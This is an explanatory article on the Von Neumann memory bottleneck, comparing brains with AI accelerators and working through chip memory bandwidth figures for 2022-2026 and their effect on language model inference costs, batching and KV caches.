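# Memory and computation in brains and AI chips: the Von Neumann bottleneck and what it means for learning

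## What is the Von Neumann bottleneck, and why are brains said to escape it?

The Von Neumann bottleneck is the limit on a computer's speed that comes from moving data between a separate memory and processor. It particularly limits artificial intelligence, because the chips that run neural networks do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers they need. Brains are said to escape it because they store what they have learned in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and compute with it there. Some people conclude that brains therefore learn better. In a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong, one participant called this a "non-speculative" advantage at tasks such as learning rocket engineering.

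### One memory for everything

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so an operator can change its task by loading a new program. Earlier machines had no stored programs. The British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes recalled in *Computers Then and Now* that operators of the ENIAC, an electronic calculator built at the University of Pennsylvania, had to set up each problem with plugs, sockets and switches. This took a long time, and the machine could hold only 20 numbers. Its designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, saw storage as the main problem. For later machines, they proposed storing both instructions and numbers in delay lines, in which pulses of sound circulate through a medium such as mercury. Wilkes wrote that the new principles allowed engineers to outdo the ENIAC with a tenth of the equipment.

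In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) described ENIAC's planned successor without going into its engineering. He divided the machine into parts for arithmetic, control, memory, input and output. The memory had to hold partial results, instructions, tables of functions and the starting values of physics problems. These uses differ, but he found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". Existing machines kept nearly all of this material outside the machine, on punched cards or teletype tape, and he argued that a really fast device would be of limited use without its own memory.

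The name is somewhat unfair to the other engineers. The historian William Aspray, who introduced a 1987 reprint of von Neumann's draft, noted that the Moore School staff had begun to consider storing instructions at least eight months before von Neumann joined them. Herman Goldstine, an army administrator, circulated the unfinished draft without von Neumann's knowledge and with only von Neumann's name on it. Eckert and Mauchly also lost their patent, because a court later ruled that circulating the draft had made the ideas public.

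John Backus, who created the programming language Fortran, coined the phrase "von Neumann bottleneck" in his 1977 Turing Award lecture, published in 1978. He explained it most plainly in *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982). The bottleneck is the connection between processor and memory. The whole contents of memory have to pass through it one word (a small, fixed-size unit of data) at a time, and any results have to return the same way. Backus was more concerned about bad programs than slow machines. He thought programmers had learned from the hardware to think one word at a time, and he wanted languages that worked on whole collections of data at once.

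*Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a short set of notes apparently by John McCarthy, who created the language LISP, replies that parallelism removes the bottleneck but a new style of programming does not by itself. It adds that programmers can get parallelism in ordinary sequential notation too. This has proved partly right. An AI accelerator, meaning a chip such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) that does the arithmetic of neural networks in parallel, reads thousands of bits at a time instead of the single word Backus described. But chip designers found it easier to add parallel arithmetic than parallel access to memory, so the bottleneck now lies in the ratio between the two.

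The other way to avoid the bottleneck is to stop separating memory from processing. Backus described a machine that Gyula Mago was designing at the University of North Carolina, in which the same cells store and process data. A tree of simpler cells carries data between them, and the layout ensures that the data for any piece of a program are already in neighbouring cells when that piece runs. Mago imagined as many as a million cells.

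### Capacity, bandwidth and latency

"Slow memory" can mean several things. Memory capacity is how much data a memory holds, in bytes. Memory bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from it or write to it each second. Latency is the delay between requesting an item and its arrival. A machine can do well on any two of these and still be limited by the third.

A hypothetical chip has 10 gigabytes of memory, with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second and a latency of 100 nanoseconds. It can do 10 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), each an addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions.

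A neural network with 20 billion weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does, takes up 20 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The chip's memory can hold only half of that, so the rest has to be stored in slower memory elsewhere. This shortage of capacity limits the network to the speed of the slower memory, however fast the chip's own memory is.

A network half the size fits exactly. To use every weight once, the chip has to read 10 gigabytes, which takes 0.1 seconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, is 20 billion operations and takes 0.002 seconds. So bandwidth limits the speed, and the arithmetic units are idle 98% of the time.

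Latency is the limit when a program follows a long chain in memory, where each entry holds the address of the next. The chip cannot request an entry until the previous one arrives, so ten million steps take a second. At eight bytes an entry, that is 80 megabytes of data, on a chip that could have moved 100 gigabytes in the same time. More bandwidth would not help. Neural networks seldom hit this limit, because the weights they need are known well in advance and can be requested early. Capacity and bandwidth matter far more for them.

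Bytes per operation, which is memory bandwidth divided by arithmetic speed, measures the balance between a chip's memory and its arithmetic. The invented chip can read 100 billion bytes and do 10 trillion operations each second, or 0.01 bytes per operation. To use all of its arithmetic capacity, it must do a hundred operations for every byte it reads. Whether that is possible depends on the job.

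### Two ways to multiply a matrix

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication is made up of inner products. An inner product multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the results, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. Backus also used the inner product as his example, and he suggested a bill as an everyday case, with prices in one list and quantities in the other.

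To multiply two matrices with N rows and N columns, a computer takes the inner product of every row of the first with every column of the second. That makes N² inner products, each with about N multiplications and N additions, so about 2N³ operations in all. The two input matrices and the output contain only 3N² numbers. Each input number is used in N multiplications, so the chip does more arithmetic per number read as the matrices get larger.

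By contrast, multiplying a matrix by a single vector of N numbers takes only N inner products, or 2N² operations, but the chip still has to read all N² entries of the matrix and uses each one only once. Making the matrix bigger does not increase the number of operations per read, since both grow in proportion to N².

With N = 10,000 and one byte per number, the invented chip would need these times:

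| Job | Operations | Bytes moved | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix times matrix | 2 trillion | 300 million | 200 ms | 3 ms |
| Matrix times one vector | 200 million | 100 million | 0.02 ms | 1 ms |
| Matrix times 50 vectors | 10 billion | 101 million | 1 ms | 1 ms |

In the top row, arithmetic limits the speed and memory hardly matters. In the middle row, memory access takes fifty times as long as the arithmetic, because the job needs half a byte per operation and the chip supplies only a hundredth of a byte.

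The bottom row shows the standard remedy, which is to process vectors in batches. If fifty vectors are ready at the same moment, the chip can read each weight once and use it fifty times, and on these figures memory and computation then come out even. The vectors in a batch usually come from different users or different training examples, so batching works only when there is enough separate work to do at the same time. The middle row applies to a system that has to process one stream of experience, one moment after another.

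The count of 3N² also holds only if all three matrices fit on the processor chip at once. Usually they don't, so programs cut the matrices into square blocks. Multiplying two blocks with sides of length b takes 2b³ operations and moves at most 4b² numbers, because the chip reads both input blocks and also reads and writes back the running totals. That is at least b/2 operations for each number moved. Blocks of side 1,000 need only 3 megabytes on the chip. They raise the memory time in the top row from 3 to 40 milliseconds, still well short of the 200 that the arithmetic takes.

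### Synapses and weights

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals with impulses, brief electrical pulses that it fires in full or not at all. An impulse runs along the cell's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At each synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If these effects together raise the voltage enough, the receiving cell fires an impulse too. Synapses change strength with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of long-term memory.

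Artificial neural networks follow the same basic scheme. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. A layer of N units that each receive the same N inputs has N² weights, and running it on one set of inputs requires the matrix-vector multiplication described above.

Brains are said to escape the bottleneck because a synapse stores its weight where the multiplication happens. Its strength is a physical property of the same junction that acts on the impulse. If a chip works this way, only the N inputs and N results have to travel, and the N² weights stay put. For N = 10,000, the traffic drops from about 100 million numbers to 20,000. *Neuromorphic Computing*, a page by a University of Edinburgh research group that designs brain-like chips, makes this argument and expects large savings in time and power because data travel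 shorter distances on average. The page sets out the group's aims and reports no measurements, but the arithmetic is sound for a layer that handles one input at a time. With large batches, most of the gain disappears because a conventional chip already uses each weight many times per read.

The brain does not escape communication altogether, either. Impulses still have to get from neuron to neuron, sometimes across the whole head.

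The brain is now presented as the alternative to von Neumann's design, although he drew on it for that design. He took over the simplified neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had treated nerve cells as elements of logic, and he likened the machine's arithmetic, control and memory parts together to the neurons that lie between the senses and the muscles. But a synapse in his account either excites the next cell or blocks it outright. It has no strength for experience to adjust, so it stores nothing. His account therefore leaves out the synapses that the idea of memory and computation sharing a place in the brain depends on, which are those whose strength changes with experience.

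Brains and chips can be compared by counting synaptic events. A synaptic event is the arrival of one impulse at one synapse, and it is usually counted as one memory read and one operation. This convention is reasonable, but it means that a brain always does one read per operation, however fast it runs, so the count is not evidence that the brain's memory and computation are balanced. The number of synaptic events per second and the amount a synapse stores still have to be measured.

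Synapses and weights also match only loosely, which affects such comparisons. A weight is an exact number that stays the same every time the network uses it, whereas a synapse is noisy. Many impulses arrive without releasing a chemical signal, and the effect of those that do release one depends on what came in over the last second or so. An artificial unit sends a number such as 0.37 in one step, while a neuron sends impulses that are all alike. If the neuron conveys a quantity by its firing rate, it may need many synaptic events to do what a chip does with one multiplication. But a synapse responds to timing, which an ordinary weight does not, and the branches of a neuron that receive the impulses do some processing of their own. There is no agreed way to convert synaptic events into chip operations.

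Networks also share weights. A language model applies the same weights to every word of a text, and an image network may apply the same small set to every patch of a picture. A synapse serves only the two cells it joins, so the brain needs separate synapses to detect an edge at the left and at the right of the visual field. A brain may therefore store fewer different things than a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses.

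Brains also learn differently from artificial neural networks. The usual training method computes the error at a network's output and traces it back through every layer to decide how each weight should change. This requires more reading and writing of the weights, which developers normally freeze before anyone uses the network. Synapses keep changing throughout life, and each must change based only on the signals that reach it. Neuroscientists have not settled how the brain uses such local signals to make useful changes.

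## How much memory do AI chips have for the arithmetic they can do?

NVIDIA's newest GPU can do about 900 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. The H100, its leading chip in 2022, could do about 600. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector takes two operations for each one-byte weight, so the new chip would have to use each weight more than 400 times per read to keep its arithmetic units busy.

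### The levels of memory

Fast memories are small because they have to be close to the arithmetic units, where there is little room. Accelerators therefore have several levels of memory, each larger and slower than the one before, and programs copy data to the faster levels as needed.

AMD has published an unusually full account of these levels for its MI455X, a GPU released in July 2026. Registers hold the few numbers a calculation is currently using. The next two levels are static random-access memory (SRAM), which keeps each bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors, on the processor itself. Main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit and so holds far more in the same space. Accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package.

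| Level | Size | Speed | Energy to fetch a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Up to 4 KB per thread | Every clock cycle | Under 1 pJ |
| Local SRAM beside the arithmetic units | 96 MB | Faster than the shared SRAM | 3–12 pJ |
| Shared SRAM (L2 cache) | 192 MB | 54 TB/s | About 12 pJ |
| HBM4 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 40–80 pJ |
| HBM of all 72 GPUs in the rack | 31 TB | 3.6 TB/s | HBM plus the link |
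| Memory of the host computer | Terabytes | 0.26 TB/s | 160–325 pJ plus the link |
| One solid-state drive | Terabytes | 0.03 TB/s | Higher still |

A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule. The energy column is a rough guide based on estimates that Mark Horowitz, a Stanford engineer, made for an older generation of chips, and on a rule of thumb that HBM takes about a quarter of the energy of ordinary memory modules. On-chip memory made with newer manufacturing takes less energy to read.

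The shared SRAM, or L2 cache, is little more than twice as fast as the HBM. The MI455X can do 20.1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so even if all its data came from the L2 cache, it would need to do about 370 operations per byte to run at full speed. Programs manage this by reusing blocks of each matrix many times in the local memory and registers. The chip has only about 1/1,500 as much local and shared SRAM as HBM.

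Speeds drop sharply outside the package. The 3.6 terabytes per second between GPUs includes traffic in both directions, so a GPU reads another's memory at no more than 1.8 terabytes per second, about a thirteenth of the speed of its own HBM. Micron's newest data-centre drive reads 28 gigabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026). One such drive would take 15 seconds to fill the MI455X's HBM, which the GPU can read in full in 19 milliseconds.

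### Chips from 2022 to 2026

Manufacturers quote several arithmetic speeds for the same chip, and the largest is often the least useful for comparison. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 50 petaFLOP/s, or 50 quadrillion operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip operations on zeros. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the speed is 17.5 petaFLOP/s. The H100's 8-bit speed is about 4 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 2 without it. All the speeds below are without sparsity.

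In *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, Tom's Hardware gives only 4-bit speeds for the TPU 8t and 8i, the newest of the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself and its cloud customers. The table assumes that these chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their 4-bit speed, as the new NVIDIA and AMD chips do.

| Accelerator | HBM | Bandwidth | 8-bit petaFLOP/s | Power | Bytes per operation |
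|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2.0 | 700 W | 0.0017 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, in GB200 (2024) | 186 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 5.0 | 1,200 W | 0.0016 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 17.5 | 2,300 W, reported | 0.0011 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 5.0 | 1,400 W | 0.0016 |
| AMD MI455X (2026) | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 20.1 | 1,700 W, projected | 0.0012 |
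| Google Ironwood (2025) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 4.6 | – | 0.0016 |
| Google TPU 8t (2026) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 6.3, estimated | – | 0.0010 |
| Google TPU 8i (2026) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 5.1, estimated | – | 0.0017 |
| **Racks of 72 GPUs** | | | | | |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 360 | About 120 kW | 0.0016 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 1,260 | About 180 kW | 0.0011 |
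| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 1,670 TB/s | 1,400 | – | 0.0012 |

The power figures for the newest GPUs are the least reliable in the table. They come from an unofficial report that Tom's Hardware relayed in *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of everything else, which gives the 180 kilowatts for a rack. If every GPU drew the reported 2.3 kilowatts all the time, very little would be left for processors, networks and cooling, so they probably draw less.

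A rack has the same bytes per operation as the chips in it, because adding GPUs multiplies the memory bandwidth and the arithmetic equally. A rack does have more memory capacity, so seventy-two GPUs can hold a network too large for one, but they must then send data over the slower links between chips.

The standard way to turn these figures into a speed limit is the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare chips. If a chip has peak arithmetic speed P and memory bandwidth B, and a job does I operations for each byte it reads, the chip's speed on that job is at most

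min(P, B × I).

Memory sets the limit whenever I is below P/B, which is one divided by the chip's bytes per operation. That threshold is about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and about 910 for Rubin. Multiplying a matrix by one vector takes only two operations per byte, so Rubin can manage at most 38 trillion operations a second, or 0.2% of its peak. These thresholds are approximate because real programs reach neither peak arithmetic speed nor peak bandwidth. Tom's Hardware, in *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, warns that actual arithmetic speeds will probably be much lower than the listed ones. But arithmetic would have to fall enormously short of its peak before memory stopped being the limit for a single vector.

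Google's two chips show that designers have some choice in how they balance memory and arithmetic. The TPU 8t is for training, and the 8i is for running finished models. The 8i can do less arithmetic than the 8t but has a third more memory bandwidth and three times the SRAM. Google sized this SRAM for the data that models keep about each conversation, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs*. If the halving of the 4-bit speeds is right, the 8i has as much bandwidth for its arithmetic as the H100 from four years earlier, and the 8t has the least of any chip in the table. In November 2026, Google announced two more versions (Vahdat 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

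### How the gap grew

William Wulf and Sally McKee described this problem in 1995, long before there were AI accelerators, and called it the "memory wall". *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells their argument. Suppose a processor does one operation per clock cycle and finds 80% of its data in a fast cache, so that it has to fetch from DRAM once in every five operations. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, DRAM limits the speed of the computation, and a faster processor would not help.

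Gholami and colleagues later found that over about 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew roughly 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 30-fold. DRAM bandwidth per operation therefore fell about 600-fold.

Part of that growth in arithmetic came from using shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a tenfold increase in computing speed. A comparison of NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin at a fixed 8 bits removes this effect. It covers only two chips from one company, but it suggests that memory has been catching up on its old rate of growth:

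| Growth every two years | Server hardware over 20 years | H100 to Rubin, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Links between chips | 1.4× | 1.8× |

Arithmetic speed is growing at the same rate as before and memory bandwidth is growing faster than it used to, so the gap is still widening, but more slowly. Nearly all of the recent widening on Nvidia's chips came between Blackwell and Rubin, when 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 3.5-fold and bandwidth 2.4-fold. Between the H100 and Blackwell, bandwidth almost kept up with arithmetic. The gap widened similarly in AMD's latest generation, which has four times the arithmetic speed and 2.9 times the bandwidth of the one before.

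With 16-bit numbers, the trend of the last two years is the opposite. Rubin does 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic against Blackwell's 2.5, but bandwidth rose much more, so bytes per operation went up by half, from 0.0032 to 0.0048. AMD's figures rose almost as much. The circuits that multiply two numbers grow roughly with the square of the number of digits, so four short multipliers take up about as much room as one twice as wide. Both companies put most of their new arithmetic into short formats. Whether memory is falling behind now depends on how short a network's numbers can be before its answers get worse.

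Bandwidth grew as much as it did because of HBM4, the latest generation of memory, which has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as before. The industry standard allows up to 8 gigabits a second per connection, or about 2 terabytes a second per stack. NVIDIA wanted more. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) recounts that the company raised its target for Rubin's total bandwidth from 13 terabytes a second in early 2025 to 22 in January 2026, then lowered the listed figure to 19.2 in September 2026 without an announcement. Memory makers had reportedly struggled to reach the higher speed, which is likely why NVIDIA lowered the figure, but the company has given no reason. Even at 22 terabytes a second, Rubin would have had 0.0013 bytes per operation, fewer than Blackwell.

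AMD's MI455X reaches a higher total memory bandwidth than Rubin with slower connections. It has 12 memory stacks to Rubin's eight, so each connection needs to run at only about 7.6 gigabits a second.

HBM is also in short supply. Patel and Singh cite an analysis in which the International Energy Agency found that the shortage emerged in 2025 and expected it to last at least until the end of 2027. By August 2026 the three companies that make HBM had reportedly sold all they could produce through 2027, and the head of one of them, SK hynix, expected tight supply until 2030. NVIDIA had planned 1 terabyte of memory for Rubin Ultra, the next version of the chip, but has now reportedly tested designs with as little as 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. These are prototypes, and NVIDIA may sell something larger. A 192-gigabyte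 Rubin Ultra would have a third less memory than the Rubin already on sale, even though every new generation for years had held more. So far the shortage threatens capacity more clearly than bandwidth, and it also limits how many accelerators companies can build.

### Why arithmetic grows faster than memory

Designers can cover the whole surface of a chip with arithmetic circuits, but HBM connects along the chip's edges. Doubling the side of a square chip gives it four times the surface but only twice the edge, so each circuit has half as much edge for reaching memory.

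Chips cannot grow much, because the machines that print them cover at most about 850 square millimetres at a time. But even on a chip of the same size, smaller transistors fit in more arithmetic while the edge stays the same length. The number of connections per millimetre of edge has risen more slowly than the amount of arithmetic, because wires and their contacts have not shrunk nearly as fast as transistors.

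Designers can respond by making each connection faster or by adding more connections. Faster signals degrade more easily. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, signals in Rubin's links to other GPUs reportedly degraded at the planned 56 gigahertz, so NVIDIA lowered the frequency to 47, which cut the links' bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 terabytes a second. More connections need more chip edge, which AMD gets by assembling its GPU from several smaller chips in one large package. That package costs more, and the memory for extra stacks is in short supply.

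The memory connections also take up space on the processor that could be used for arithmetic. NVIDIA now offers partners a design that moves the memory controller, the circuit that manages reads and writes, off the processor and into the bottom layer of the HBM stack. NVIDIA says this leaves room for up to 30% more arithmetic and gives up to 30% more bandwidth per stack (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*). If a customer took both gains in full, the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic would stay the same.

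With more SRAM on the processor, less data would have to cross the chip's edge. But SRAM takes up area that arithmetic circuits could use, and its cells have lately shrunk much less than those circuits with each manufacturing generation. Stacking memory on top of the processor would let data cross the whole surface instead of just the edge. However, the processor already gives off a kilowatt or more of heat, and DRAM works badly when hot. Some companies build chips around SRAM or compute inside the memory, with large sacrifices elsewhere.

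### What it costs to move a bit

Even if a chip had unlimited connections, energy would limit how much data it could move. A wire stores electric charge, and a longer wire stores more. The chip has to add or remove that charge to change the signal, so the energy to send a bit grows in proportion to the distance. As a rule of thumb, moving one bit one millimetre across a modern processor takes about a tenth of a picojoule, so moving a byte 10 millimetres takes about 8 picojoules. HBM needs less energy than ordinary memory modules partly because it sits millimetres from the processor instead of several centimetres away on a circuit board.

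Horowitz estimated that a 16-bit multiplication took 1.1 picojoules and a 32-bit one 3.7, while fetching 64 bits from ordinary DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600. Patel and Singh describe this as a gap of roughly a thousandfold. These figures are for an old manufacturing process and compare fetching eight bytes with a single operation, so they are a poor guide to a chip that reads 8-bit weights from HBM.

Rubin's specifications allow a more current estimate. At 2,300 watts and 17.5 quadrillion operations a second, the chip uses at most 0.13 picojoules per operation, even if all of its power goes into arithmetic. Reading a byte from HBM takes around 40 picojoules, the low end of the range above, or about 300 times the energy of one operation. Micron says its HBM4 is over 20% more efficient than the previous generation, which would lower the ratio but leave it in the hundreds.

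At 40 picojoules a byte, Rubin's memory uses nearly 800 watts at full bandwidth, about a third of the chip's reported power. Multiplying a matrix by one vector at full speed takes half a byte per operation, so the memory would have to supply 8,750 terabytes a second. At the same energy per byte, that would take 350 kilowatts, nearly twice the power of a Vera Rubin rack.

Designers could instead accept slower arithmetic. Gholami and colleagues argue for accelerators with lower peak speeds, better caches and more memory, and point out that ordinary processors already beat GPUs on jobs limited by bandwidth. Google moved modestly in this direction with the TPU 8i. According to ServeTheHome (2026), when Google presented this generation of chips at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, it said that running models needs more HBM bandwidth.

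## What does slow memory do to a language model in use?

When a language model answers one person, its chips use less than 1% of their arithmetic capacity because they have to read the model's weights from main memory again for every token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). Companies avoid most of this waste by serving hundreds of people at once, so slow memory mainly raises the price for anyone who can't serve that many.

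### How a model writes one token

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the computer goes through these steps:

1. It turns the most recent token into a vector of several thousand numbers.
2. It passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 of them. Each layer starts with attention, which brings in information from earlier in the text. The computer multiplies the vector by weight matrices to get three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and adds up those tokens' values, counting the best matches most heavily. Another matrix converts the result back into an ordinary vector.
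3. The layer ends with a feedforward block, which multiplies the vector by one large matrix, applies a simple function and multiplies by another.
4. After the last layer, a final matrix gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. The computer picks a token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text.

In an ordinary model, called a dense model, the chip uses every weight for every token. It applies each weight to only one vector, so it does just two operations per weight. The chip also cannot keep the weights close to its arithmetic units for the next token. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of shared SRAM and 80 gigabytes of main memory, so by the last layer it has overwritten the weights of the first. Nor can the chip start on the next token early, because step 1 needs the token that step 4 produces.

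Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient than writing the answer. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and use each weight it loads for every token. Engineers call reading the prompt "prefill" and writing the answer "decoding". According to the online explainer *Inference Arithmetic*, a chip with the H100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth is limited by memory when it processes fewer than 295 tokens together and by arithmetic when it processes more. A one-page prompt is longer than that, but decoding for one user processes only one token at a time.

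### One user on twenty chips

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a LessWrong post from September 2023, works through the example of a hypothetical model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights, spread over 20 H100s so that each chip holds 5% of every layer. Generating one token takes 3.2 trillion operations, which the chips can do in about 0.05 milliseconds at 3 petaFLOP/s each. Reading the 1.6 terabytes of weights from memory takes 27 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second per chip. The chips therefore use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity when serving one user, and about 20% when 100 users share each read.

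The post overstates the H100's arithmetic speed, which is about 2 petaFLOP/s without sparsity, and slightly understates its bandwidth. The table below repeats the calculation with the figures in NVIDIA's data sheet, then does the same calculation for NVIDIA's 2026 rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

| | 20 H100s, post's figures | 20 H100s, data sheet | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.05 ms | 0.08 ms | 0.0025 ms |
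| Reading the weights | 27 ms | 24 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Arithmetic capacity in use, one user | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic capacity in use, 100 users | 20% | 34% | 22% |
| Users needed to fill the chips | 500 | 295 | 450 |
| Most tokens per second for each user | 38 | 42 | 875 |

The correction slightly improves the H100s' result, but they still leave over 99% of their arithmetic capacity unused when serving one user. The new rack could serve that user about 20 times faster because it has about 20 times the bandwidth, though it would leave slightly more of its capacity unused than the H100s do.

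The model's size is realistic. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, on NVIDIA's previous rack. But the 20 H100s have 1.6 terabytes of memory between them, and the weights would fill it. That leaves no room for conversation data, so the post's 100 users would need more chips. The calculation also leaves out the time chips spend exchanging results, which matters a great deal at the new rack's speed.

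### Why more chips help only up to a point

When several GPUs share a model, each has fewer weights to read. But after each matrix multiplication they have to combine their partial results, and an exchange takes several microseconds however little data it carries. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated how these two effects trade off. In the simplest version, a model on N GPUs takes

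T = 2a(√N − 1) + R/N

to write one token. R is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights. The other term is the delay from the exchanges, in which a is the number of layers times four exchanges per layer times about one microsecond for each hop between GPUs. The square root appears because it is best to cut each matrix along both sides, so that each exchange involves only about √N of the GPUs.

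For Llama 3 70B, a later Meta model of the same size, with 16-bit weights on H100s, R is about 42 milliseconds and a is 0.32 milliseconds. T is smallest at 26 GPUs, where the model generates 234 tokens a second. This is ten times the rate at which one GPU could read the weights, but it takes 26 times the hardware. Beyond 26 GPUs, the added exchange time exceeds the reading time saved.

At the best number of GPUs, T grows roughly with the cube root of R, so doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the wait for a token by only about a fifth. Erdil tested this against chips from Groq, a company that keeps all of a model's weights in SRAM. Each Groq chip has about 24 times the H100's bandwidth, but Groq's service was two to three times as fast as the best one on NVIDIA chips, which is consistent with the cube root of 24, about 2.9.

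So the 875 tokens a second in the table is too optimistic. A model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token, and Erdil puts the fixed delay of each at 6.8 microseconds on H100s, for a total of 2.2 milliseconds. That is about twice as long as the new rack needs to read the weights. NVIDIA may have shortened the delay since, but memory is no longer clearly the slowest part. Erdil concludes that for short texts, communication delays limit large providers' speed more than memory bandwidth does. Memory has more effect on the price.

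### Sharing each read

To share each read between users, the server batches the latest tokens of their conversations. On a single chip that holds the whole model, Erdil's formula for the time per token is

max(pW/B, 2Wb/C)

where W is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the arithmetic speed and b the number of users in the batch. The left-hand term is the time to read the weights, which does not depend on b. The right-hand term is the arithmetic, which does.

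The two are equal when b = pC/2B, or 295 for one-byte weights on the H100. Until the batch reaches that size, the provider can add users at almost no extra cost and without slowing anyone's answer. Beyond it, everyone's answer slows down and the cost per token stops falling, so the provider should start a second copy of the model instead. Erdil assumes that real chips sustain about 70% of their peak arithmetic speed and 75% of their peak bandwidth, which lowers the best batch size only to about 275.

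The 2023 post puts the number at 1,000, based on a chip doing 1,000 operations for each byte it reads. But each one-byte weight needs two operations, so the post's own figures give 500. The difference changes how large a service has to be. If each person uses the model for ten minutes a day, 1,000 simultaneous users imply 144,000 people, and 295 imply about 42,000. These totals assume that people spread their use evenly over the day and that the model writes the whole time they are connected. Neither is true, and the post suggests that a reliable service might need close to a million people.

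Providers that want fast answers use smaller batches, because the data that GPUs send each other grows with the number of users, while weight reads do not. In Erdil's estimates of the best balance between speed and price, batches range from 58 users for a large dense model to about 250 for models that use only part of their weights at a time. Users can only share a batch if they use the same weights, so a model that learned separately for each user would lose much of the saving from batching.

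### The KV cache

Step 2 above needs the keys and values of every earlier token in the conversation. Recomputing them for each new token would mean processing the whole text again, so servers store them in a KV cache. Each conversation has its own cache, though conversations that begin with the same text can share that part. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to generate the next one.

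Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes up 36 gigabytes. The weights take up 244 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so when the chips serve seven such conversations at once, they read more cache than weights. The cache for a hundred such conversations would fill the memory of 45 H100s, leaving no room for the weights.

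Adding users does not lower this cost per user, because each one needs a separate cache. Erdil calculated that at $2 an hour for an H100, reading Mistral's cache at this length costs about $6 per million tokens written, whatever the batch size. The design of the cache also limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity attention can use. Attention uses several sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, and designers can save memory by having a group of g heads share the same keys and values. The chip then does at most 2g operations for each stored number, or g operations per byte if the numbers are 16-bit. An H100 can do about 295 such operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so without grouping, attention can use at most about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Mistral's groups of 12 raise this limit to about 4%.

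The cache also changes the result for the 2026 rack. Suppose 450 people use the 1.6-trillion-weight model at once, and each conversation has a 36-gigabyte cache like Mistral's. The caches add up to 16 terabytes, which just fits beside the weights. Reading the weights and caches takes nearly 13 milliseconds per token instead of 1.1, so each user gets at most 79 tokens a second. The rack uses about a tenth of its arithmetic capacity, even though there are enough users to share the weights.

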